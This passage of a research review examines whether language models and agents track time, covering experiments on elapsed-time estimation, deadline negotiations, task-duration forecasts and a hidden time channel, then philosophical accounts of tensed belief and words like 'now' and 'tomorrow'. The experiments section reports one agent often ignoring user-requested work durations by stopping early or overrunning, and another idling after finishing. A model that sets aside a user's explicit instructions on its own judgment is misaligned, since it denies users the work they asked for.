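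Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, produced 111 of the 116 errors. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none, so not all current models make these errors.

When Su and colleagues inserted a clock reading before the model answered, 18 of 93 responses treated an expired appointment as still to come after a 30-day absence, and 30 of 93 did so after 120 days, even though a longer absence ought to make the expiry easier to recognise. When they instead stated that the date had passed, 54% of the responses used words associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the conversation showed that the user had attended. Some of that wording was hedged. The model can infer from elapsed time only that the appointment is over, so it would have to ask whether the user went.

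### Can the length of a text stand in for time?

Writing takes time, so the amount of text in a conversation carries some information about how long it lasted. Wang and colleagues propose what they call the Token-Time Hypothesis, that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer from the length of a text how much real time has passed. The conversion is

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

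The number of seconds per token is fairly stable for the model's own output. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 1,500-token answer takes 30 seconds. The rate for the user's messages can be almost anything, because a user may think for an hour before typing six words, or paste in ten pages at once. Converting tokens to time doesn't help with the flight price, because the follow-up question has the same number of tokens whether the user sends it after two minutes or two days.

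In their first test, Wang and colleagues showed six open models pairs of chatbot answers to the same question and asked which had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that one model had written both answers at a constant speed. The models were right 67–92% of the time from the text alone and 93–100% when the prompt included the token counts.

The researchers then added made-up timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time, and kept the token counts in the prompt. The correct response was now to follow the timestamps. The two small models did so in only 13% and 16% of cases and the two large ones in 40% and 49%, but the two models trained to reason did so in 94% and 99%. Models evidently associate longer texts with longer writing times, and the reasoning models could override that association when given timestamps. But all six were judging other models' finished answers,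 so the test doesn't show that they tracked the passage of time themselves.

The second test added a plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions. On average, answers became 10.6% shorter for common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter for school mathematics and 5.5% shorter for difficult science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the common-sense and mathematics questions, and rose for five of the six models on the science questions. This behaviour is useful, but it requires only knowing that people in a hurry want short answers, not a sense of time.

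The last test was a game in which a model searches a grid for a bomb before it explodes. Every 500 tokens of reasoning used about five seconds of game time, and the game showed the model how many seconds remained at each step. Two of the four models tested, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less per step as the time ran down. Because the game supplied the countdown, this is evidence that models can use information about time when they are given it, but not that they can track time themselves.

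### Turns are easier than seconds

A negotiation with a deadline tests whether a model keeps time when nobody supplies a countdown. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a ChatGPT model, negotiate a job contract, one as the manager and the other as the candidate. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. Both copies were told this rule.

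The agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when every message also included the seconds remaining. When the limit was on the number of messages instead of the time, they agreed in 98–100% of cases, even with only five messages between them.

The timed agents had enough opportunity to succeed. Those without a countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were enough under a message limit. They also had most of the information they needed to keep time. At the speaking rate given in the prompt, an average message of 93 words takes 37 seconds, so a four-minute limit leaves room for about six messages. The agents rarely acted on this conversion from text to time, which Wang and colleagues describe.

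Not knowing the remaining time was only part of the agents' problem. They closed more deals when Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with repeated reminders that the deadline was approaching, without giving a number. An agent that reads "137 seconds left" still has to infer that it should accept a decent offer, and the reminders come closer to stating that.

In May 2026 the researchers also instructed three models without a clock to work out, before each move, how much time had passed and how much was left. The table shows how often each model reached a deal with this instruction.

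| Model | Limit stated once | Told to track the time | Remaining time supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with the true countdown. Its estimates can't have been more accurate than the countdown, so the benefit probably came from having to write about the deadline before each move. The instruction to estimate didn't help GPT-5-mini, and when the researchers removed the speaking delay, the model did much worse with the instruction than without it.

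The effect of a countdown varied considerably across the other models. Qwen3-8B without reasoning closed about 31% of deals with or without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost none either way, but this is little evidence about its sense of time, because a model that rarely agrees to anything will miss most deadlines. The study did not compare the models with people, who might also do badly if they heard a time limit once and had no watch.

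### How long did that take?

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), four models estimated how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary, and then did the task. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Their estimates correlated somewhat with the actual times (0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o). The other two, both small open models, tended to guess too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

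The errors persisted in six longer jobs that required tools, such as debugging a project with several files. Estimates made beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Estimates made afterwards were worse, and GPT-4o estimated that some ten-minute jobs had taken 30 seconds.

Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer, and reports that they were almost always right when the pairs were chosen at random. They did no better than chance on 26 pairs chosen to be hard, some with very small differences. In one of these pairs, the actual times were 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

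GPT-5 got only two of the 11 pairs right in which the task labelled as harder was actually quicker. A model that guessed would do this badly about 3% of the time, but if all four models tested were guessing, the chance that at least one would do this badly is about one in eight.

Garikaparthi concludes that models have "zero temporal proprioception", whereas Wang and colleagues conclude that they have some awareness of time passing. Both sets of results can be right, because converting tokens to time requires both a token count and a speed. In the comparison of chatbot answers, the prompt stated that the speed was constant, so the models only had to tell which text was longer. In the bomb game, the program converted tokens to time for them.

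The models Garikaparthi tested had to give a time in seconds without knowing how fast they were running. By his estimate, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer, so even a model that knew the exact length of its answer couldn't have known how long it would take to generate. The TicToc and appointment studies instead measure whether a model acts on times it already has.

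*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how models' estimates of elapsed time change with the evidence available. After Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had finished runs of 23 tasks, the researchers asked each model how long its own runs had taken. With the original session available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit signs of time from the transcript, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two. The good estimates therefore depended heavily on written evidence, and many of the agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings.

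The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' private reasoning, and this probably exaggerates the effect. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions. A model may spend nearly all its time reasoning on these, so the researchers had removed much of the text whose length could have indicated how long the work took. Without those questions, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 to 2.0. In longer jobs, the number of visible steps can also indicate how much time has passed. In a preliminary study with Claude Code, that number correlated with running time at 0.91.

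The models also forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high. But the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the models could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. The errors are smaller than the factors of 5 to 10 that Garikaparthi found for agents, but the tasks differ, so the comparison can't show how much models have improved.

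Newer models do not simply repeat how long a person would take. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself.

### Working for as long as the user asks

A user may also tell an agent to work on something for an hour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the same three models each of the 222 tasks three times, with a different requested duration each time. These durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and the longest for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Every agent could check a clock.

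| Model | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error factor | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It usually overran the shortest requested times and stopped early on the longest. Fable ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and the other two models in OpenAI's Codex, so the researchers also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on some tasks. Astra still followed the requested times far more closely, so most of the difference comes from the models.

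A model can lose track of time even with a clock, as one of Fable's overruns shows. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time, then started counting from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. The researchers measured Fable's speed at roughly 80 tokens per second, so 75 seconds is about 6,000 tokens and ten minutes is about 48,000. Fable could have noticed the overrun from the length of its own reasoning if it had known its speed and kept count.

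An agent can keep to the requested time without making good use of it. The researchers could classify 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them the agent put itself to sleep after apparently finishing, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. More time often didn't help much anyway, since Astra scored higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only 23% of tasks.

Fable's early stops may therefore often have been sensible, though they weren't what the user had asked for. It responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. When asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes on one optimisation problem, it stopped after 4, 12 and 61.

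### Supplying elapsed time outside the conversation

Software can show a model that time has passed between messages by recording the gap in the text. *TIME* describes a training method that uses "ticks", user turns that contain only a timestamp. Three ticks between two messages record the wait, and a model trained on conversations with ticks can learn to respond to it.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried supplying the elapsed time without putting it in the text. A program turns the number of seconds since some event into 31 numbers, and a small trained component uses these to adjust the model's activations. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the new list is

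h′ = h + α(γh + β),

where γ and β depend on the elapsed time and α is a learned setting for how strongly they act. The researchers kept the original weights of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, fixed and trained only these additions and some adapters, 0.3% of the total.

The prompt describes a situation, and the model chooses one of four actions. In one possible prompt, a stored result is valid for ten minutes, so the model should reuse it if less time has passed and refresh it otherwise. In the flight price example, the model should reuse the fare after 120 seconds and search again after 172,800 seconds.

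| How the model gets the elapsed time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True time through the hidden channel | 93% |
| Hidden channel set to zero | 55% |
| Time from a different example through the hidden channel | 33% |
| Time written in the prompt, after training on such prompts | 99% |

The best evidence that the model used the channel is its response to the wrong times. When the wrong time called for a different action that was among the four choices, the model chose that action in 88–92% of cases, applying the rule in the prompt to whatever number it received.

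An outside clock measured the time, so this doesn't show that a model can keep time. Plain text gave better results than the hidden channel after comparable training. The model also didn't learn a general idea of expiry. Its accuracy fell to 51% on questions about when a usage quota resets, which it had seen in training only in combination with other rules. A simple linear classifier reached 71% when given the same time features and a hand-made description of the situation.

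Siavoshian and colleagues point out that ordinary code is better for a plain expiry check. The main advantage of a separate channel is that users and web pages can't write to it, whereas they can put false times into the text. When the text gave a wrong time and the channel gave the true one, the model followed the channel in 91% of cases. If the outside clock were wrong, this reliance on the channel would lead the model to reject a correct time in the text.

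## What would it take for a system to represent the present?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot at nine in the morning, "Remind me at two o'clock to phone the bank." A language model on its own can reply but can't send the reminder. Putting the date and the time, 9:00, in its prompt isn't enough, because nothing runs the model again at two. An agent could send the reminder if the program around the model keeps a clock running, stores notes and runs the model at the right time.

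Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several requirements for representing the present. They mostly had people and animals in mind, but their proposals also apply to the model alone, the model with a date in its prompt, and the agent with a running clock and a memory.

### Beliefs that change with the time

Mellor (1980), in *The Self from Time to Time*, argues that agents need beliefs that change as time passes. In the morning, the user rightly believes that two o'clock is still to come. At two, the user has to replace this belief with the belief that it is now two o'clock, and this change makes the user pick up the phone. Mellor agrees with Perry that beliefs that stay the same can't prompt the user to act in this way, and concludes that an agent needs "what is in effect an internal clock".

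It is less clear why the clock has to be internal. Mellor admits that our internal clocks often go wrong, and says that hearing "It's two o'clock now" is valuable because it can give the hearer the right belief at the right moment. A forgetful person who relies entirely on a church bell will still phone the bank on time. So the argument supports only the weaker requirement that something must change with the time and affect the agent soon enough to influence what it does.

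A clock alone isn't an agent, though. Mellor notes that clocks produce true statements of the time all day, mostly with nobody listening, and that Big Ben is not a self. It changes with the time, but all it does at two o'clock is strike.

The model alone fails even the weaker requirement, because its weights don't change as time passes. The model with a date in its prompt starts with a correct time, but that time doesn't change either. The agent passes if its program gives the model the new time when there is something to do. If the program only writes the time to a file that the model never reads, the agent has a clock but gains nothing from it.

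### Acting on the present without a symbol for it

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry describes the people of Z-land, who never travel and know of nowhere else. When they see rain, they think "it is raining" and take an umbrella. Their thought is about the weather in Z-land because rain there causes it and they put up their umbrellas there. Perry calls Z-land an unarticulated constituent, meaning that whether the thought is true depends on the place even though no part of the thought stands for it.

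*Temporal Metaphysics in Z-Land* applies this idea to time. When we think of a lecture as past, we seem to be describing only the lecture, but we are really relating it to another time, which the thought leaves out. Mellor later took a similar view of "now". According to Tsompanidis, in *Explaining Tensed Belief*, he came to treat the content of a belief such as "I face food now" as a function,

f(X, Y) = X faces food at Y,

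where X is whoever has the belief and Y is the time at which they have it. The creature doesn't have to work out X or Y. If seeing the food causes the belief, and the belief makes the creature eat at once, it will eat at the right time. Mellor called this mechanism "simplicity itself: the contiguity of cause and effect".

If a user writes "My kitchen is on fire", a model can tell them to get out and call the fire brigade without knowing what year it is, because the message describes the present and the reply arrives seconds later. But the model also stores much of what it knows about office holders and prices without reference to a time, and it may use that information years after it was recorded. It is then like a Z-lander who is moved overnight to a desert and takes an umbrella because it was raining at home. The thought "it is raining" doesn't mention a place, so the Z-lander can't find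 the mistake by examining it.

A system can therefore do without a symbol for the present only when the delay between cause and use is short compared with the time it takes the facts to change. An agent that acts on a search result from a few seconds ago usually meets this condition. The phone call to the bank doesn't, because five hours separate the request from the reminder.

Tsompanidis objects that getting information at the right time isn't enough either. He adapts an example from Mark Richard about a woman, here called Maria, who thinks her perceptions show how things will be a few seconds in the future. When the phone rings, she waits a few seconds before answering it. Her hearing works normally, but she doesn't take what she hears to be happening now. Mellor might reply that nobody could be like this, but some language models come close to being like Maria. Gemini 3 Pro, for example,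 treated search results from the actual present as simulated.

A frog that can only snap at flies in front of it may not need a symbol for the present, because it has no other time to confuse with it. But a language model can treat the same text as history, forecast, fiction or news, so it needs some way to mark which information is about the present.

### From "today" to "yesterday"

Kaplan asked what it takes to keep a belief as time passes. Suppose somebody thinks on Monday, "Today is a nice day." If they think the same words on Tuesday, they have a new belief about Tuesday. It seems they have to change "today" to "yesterday" to keep their belief about Monday.

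The case of Rip Van Winkle, which Perry also discusses, makes this answer look odd. Rip wakes after twenty years believing he has slept for one night. He thinks "Yesterday was a nice day", but his thought is now about the wrong day. If he can keep his original belief only by making the right adjustment, he has lost it just by oversleeping. Kaplan found this strange, but the philosopher Gareth Evans accepted it. He compared Rip to someone who loses track of an object and can then no longer hold the same beliefs about it.

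Evans's answer seems too strict, since Rip can still remember the day and think of it as the day he went into the mountains. He has lost only his knowledge of how long ago it was. To recover that, he needs the date of that day and today's date, and a stranger could tell him both.

*When and How-Long*, which describes a computer model of time perception, distinguishes two ways to record when something happened. One is centred on the present, as in "John was here one hour ago", and the system has to keep updating this record as time passes. The other places the event on a timeline. Latham, Miller and Pedersen (2024) make a similar distinction in *Mental time travel in animals* and point out that you can't work out from a timeline alone how long ago an event was. Somebody may know that a new bed arrived on 20 May, a quarrel followed on 22 May and a wedding took place on 25 May, but not know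 today's date.

With a timeline, only one thing needs to change:

time since the event = present time − time of the event.

An agent with a thousand dated notes doesn't have to rewrite them each day. The note "The user was ill on 6 May" stays true, while "The user is ill today" will mislead the agent next week. With a clock, the agent can turn "6 May" into "yesterday" on 7 May and "a week ago" on 13 May.

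A language model on its own is in Rip Van Winkle's position, and nobody tells it the date. With a date in the prompt, it can place dated facts correctly, but if the conversation continues past midnight, its "yesterday" will be off by a day. An agent has the information it needs if it dates its notes and checks the clock before using them. It may still fail to combine the notes with the current time, as some models did when they told a user to prepare for an appointment that had passed.

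Tsompanidis would probably want more than a subtraction. He says he thinks "the class has started" because he earlier thought "the class starts now" and time has passed since. An agent that works everything out afresh from its notes doesn't carry a belief forward in this way, though it would be hard to tell this from its behavior if the notes are complete.

### Updating a picture and reasoning about times

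Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack's *Thinking in and about time* (2019) distinguishes two systems for dealing with time. The first, temporal updating, maintains a picture of how things are. It works "by changing representations, rather than by representing change" (quoted in Kelly, Prabhakar and Khemlani, *Updating and reasoning*, 2019). For example, if a dog sees somebody move its food from a box to a basket, its picture now has the food in the basket, and needn't include the fact that the food was ever in the box.

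The second system, temporal reasoning, can represent other times and their order. According to *'No idea of time'*, a study of autistic children, the theory is that updating is present in early infancy and reasoning develops at around age five. Hoerl and McCormack think animals have only the first system.

On this theory, young children keep up with the present before they can think about a particular day, such as Tuesday. A language model has the second ability without the first. It can reason about dates in a text, as most of the models that Su and colleagues tested did almost without error, but on its own it has no representation of the present that updates as the world changes.

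A date in the prompt updates the picture once. An agent can add new information to its context all day, but Hoerl and McCormack mean something slightly different by updating: the new information replaces the old, as the basket replaces the box in the dog's picture. An agent's context can hold both Monday's fare of €240 and Wednesday's fare of €310, so the agent has to work out which is current. Having both lets the agent report that the fare rose, but it may also use the old price by mistake, which a system that had overwritten that price could not do.

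Other psychologists doubt that there are exactly two systems. Kelly and colleagues point out that a person can recall yesterday's breakfast, class and meeting in order without updating anything or inferring anything new. Melnikoff and Bargh (2019) argue that a single system becomes able to represent time. These objections matter less for building an agent than for theories of the mind, because an agent has to keep its information current and reason about other times whether one mechanism does both or several do.

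### Does the present have to come through the senses?

In the earlier *Tensed Belief* (2011), Tsompanidis argues that beliefs about the present depend on elements that are not fully conceptual. He follows the philosopher Tyler Burge and compares these beliefs with beliefs about space, which depend on perceiving where things are.

We can think about the present without saying anything, which is one reason to look beyond words. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart proposed that "now" means "the time of this utterance". But a student who wakes at 10.30, realises that her class is starting and runs for the bus may not have uttered a word. Somebody who hears a shout behind them turns round before putting anything into a sentence.

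A related argument applies to systems that receive only text. A system can use a clock reading of 14:00 to tell the time only if it treats the reading as current. Adding the words "this reading is current" doesn't help, because those words may also be old, and so may any further sentence added to confirm them. At some point, the system has to use a reading because it has just arrived, without relying on another sentence to confirm that it is current.

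However, the link doesn't have to be a sense like sight or hearing. Perception itself lags behind the present. We see stars that burned out long ago, and even a nearby event is slightly in the past by the time the brain has processed it. Tsompanidis himself uses these delays to argue against theories that connect "now" directly to an objective present. If people can represent the present despite a short delay, it is hard to see why an agent couldn't do so using a clock reading that is half a second old.

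Representing the present may take more than a current clock reading. In another commentary on Hoerl and McCormack, Ben Kenward and Michael Pilling (2019) argue that we experience the present as something happening, not as a still picture. An agent that checks a clock every minute gets a series of separate readings, which may be nothing like that experience, though the agent doesn't need the experience to send a reminder at two o'clock.

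All three systems fail if representing the present requires senses. If it requires only fresh information that affects what the system does, the agent passes whenever it acts promptly on a clock reading. The model with a date in its prompt passes briefly, while the date is new, and the model alone passes only for what the user has just told it. The second standard seems right for acting on time.

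### Whose "now" is it?

When a model writes "now", we can ask which time the word refers to, as well as what time the model takes it to be. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about answering machines. A caller who hears the message "I am not here now" learns something true. Yet, as Sidelle explains in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, almost everyone agrees that "I", "here" and "now" refer to the speaker, the place and the time of an utterance. This seems to make "I am here now" true, and "I am not here now" false, whenever anybody says them.

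*On Detonating* (2025) argues that asking when the speech act takes place won't solve the puzzle, because the answer is often unclear. If somebody leaves a note on their door saying they are out, it is unclear whether they tell each visitor this when they write the note or when the visitor reads it. Yet we usually know which time the words refer to.

| Message | Time it refers to |
|---|---|
| "I'm not in right now", on an office door | Each time somebody reads it |
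| "It's raining now, so I'm not biking to work", in a note | When the writer wrote it |
| "The Sun is now finally out", on a postcard | When the writer wrote it |
| "Today you all received a phone call", in a message for after the speaker's death | The day the audience receives it |

The paper proposes that a speaker sets a condition for each use of "now", and that the word refers to the time when that condition holds. For the note on the door, the condition is that somebody is reading it.

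Others solve the puzzle differently. *Shifty Characters* holds that the rules for "now" change when people use certain recording technologies. Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, keeps the usual rule and says callers make believe that the owner is speaking at the other end of the line. Plumer (1993), in *A Here-Now Theory of Indexicality*, says that playing a recording is not a new use of the words, but that we sometimes treat it as one.

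Chatbots usually write and deliver an answer within seconds, so it rarely matters whether "now" means the time of writing or the time of reading. But if an agent writes "The report is due today" in an email at 11 p.m. and a colleague reads it the next morning, the colleague will probably take "today" to mean the day of reading. The agent could avoid the problem by writing the date instead.

When a language model states that somebody is "currently" prime minister, it may be drawing on sentences that journalists wrote two years earlier. But the model usually writes a new sentence in reply to a new question, so the user can reasonably take "currently" to mean the time of the answer. If the prime minister has changed since the training text ended, the answer is false, even though it would have been true then. If the answer were instead a recording of the journalists' words, "currently" could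 refer to the time when they wrote, and the answer might be true.

On some theories, a model cannot use "now" by itself. Plumer thinks that using a word requires thinking it, since otherwise "mere parroting" would count. *On Detonating* requires a user of the word who has intentions, perhaps the developer or whoever runs the agent. Mellor's account requires neither thought nor such a user, and needs people only to give the words their meaning. A clock's announcement that it is two o'clock is true if the clock makes it at two. Mellor's account seems the most useful for judging a chatbot's answers, because it lets us call "It is 2026 now" true or false without settling whether the chatbot thinks.

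### A test of "tomorrow"

A system also has to recognise when words like "today" are relative to the time when somebody else spoke. Suppose a colleague says on Friday, "On Monday, Andrew said that he is leaving tomorrow." Here "tomorrow" means Saturday. If the colleague instead quotes Andrew directly, saying "On Monday, Andrew said, 'I'm leaving tomorrow'", it means Tuesday. In English, direct quotation shifts the reference of such words to the quoted speaker's situation, while an ordinary report does not.

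In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) tested whether models follow this rule for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". They had GPT-4o write 100 sentences for each word, each in four versions that varied whether the sentence quoted somebody directly and whether the story before it made the shifted or the unshifted reading more natural. For instance, after a story about how arrogant Peter is, "Peter says that I am smart" may suggest that Peter is praising himself, but "I" still refers to the person telling the story. The models chose between the two readings in 1,600 questions.

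The four models averaged 99% on "I" without quotation marks. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged over 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17% when the story suggested the wrong reading. For "here" without quotation marks, all four relied almost entirely on the story.

With "tomorrow", Claude and Gemini chose the unshifted reading every time, GPT-4o in 94% of cases and DeepSeek in 83%. That reading is correct for sentences without quotation marks, so the models scored well on them. But a model that always chooses it gets every quoted sentence wrong and scores 50% overall, so high scores on the unquoted sentences alone don't show that a model can tell the two cases apart.

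If a user pastes in an old email that ends "See you tomorrow", a model with the same bias might think the meeting is the day after the user's message. Zhou and colleagues' search agents sometimes made the opposite mistake, treating the date of a past event as the present.

The test has limits. The models are now old, Oğuz and colleagues checked only a quarter of the questions by hand, and one of the tested models wrote the questions. The only word about time in the test was "tomorrow", so the results don't show how the models interpret "now". The stories also supply the situation, so the test measures whether models follow the rules for indexicals, not whether they know the actual date.

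### Is "The current date is 6 May" a belief about now?

Including this sentence in a prompt seems to give a model what it lacked, but it could also be just another sentence with a date in it, like thousands in the model's training data.

One argument for the first view is that people often get beliefs about the present from sentences. If somebody asks the time and hears "It's two o'clock", we normally accept that they have learned what time it is, not just a fact about a sentence. They hear the words at two and immediately change what they believe. A date in a prompt can work in the same way, since a program takes it from a clock and the model uses it to produce the answer. The next day, the program will insert a different date, and the model may give a different age for someone or warn that a deadline has passed.

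However, the wording of "Today is 6 May" doesn't show whether "today" is the day of reading. On Kaplan's account, if dates work like names, the sentence expresses on 6 May only that 6 May is 6 May, which everyone already knows. It is informative because the reader takes "today" to be the day of reading. An identical sentence in an old email doesn't give the reader the current date, so the model must rely on more than the wording to treat the one in the system prompt differently.

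The experiments suggest that models do this only in part. A date in the prompt usually changed the year that a small model stated but not its verb tenses, and models often still answered from the old map of Vietnam despite the date. Claude Opus 5.5, however, switched to the old map when the prompt gave a date before the reform, so the date affected more than that model's answer to "What is the date?"

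So the sentence can give a model a de nunc belief, in the practical sense of a state that guides what it writes about the present. The more widely the model applies the sentence, the more fully it has such a belief. The belief lasts only as long as the date stays right.

### How could we tell?

Researchers can't ask animals what they know about time, so they have to infer it from behavior. Scrub-jays hide food and return for it later, and Latham and colleagues note that knowing how long ago they hid it would help the birds, because food goes bad. Likewise, what a system does is better evidence than its answer to "What time is it?"

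Tsompanidis lists what a theory of beliefs about the present should explain, including timely action, how these beliefs change as time passes, and our ability to share them. Several of these could be turned into tests for a machine.

| Criterion | Possible test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Timely action | Ask at different hours for a reminder at two o'clock | The reminder always comes after the same delay, or only when the user writes again |
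| Revision | Return to a conversation after an hour, a day and a month | "Today" still means the first day |
| Agreement | Change the clock and nothing else | The stated date changes, but the tenses or the choice of facts do not |
| Other people's times | Put "today" in a new message and in an old letter | The system gives both the same date |
| Correction | Stop the clock while newly dated messages keep arriving | The system trusts the clock anyway, or dismisses the messages as fakes |

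An alarm clock passes the first test, so no single test is enough. The test of agreement is the most demanding, because it shows whether one estimate of the present affects everything that depends on it. This test has to use facts the model has learned, such as what an old map and a new map show.

It also matters whether a model's errors in tense and in choice of fact occur together. Suppose a model gets the tense right in 80 of 100 trials and chooses the right fact in 80. If separate mechanisms produce the two and their errors are independent, both should be right in about 64 trials. If both depend on one estimate of the date, and nearly all the errors come from that estimate, both should be right in nearly 80. A high number alone wouldn't prove that they share an estimate, since some prompts may be harder in every respect. Researchers would also have to change only the date and check whether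 the tense and the choice of fact change in the same trials.
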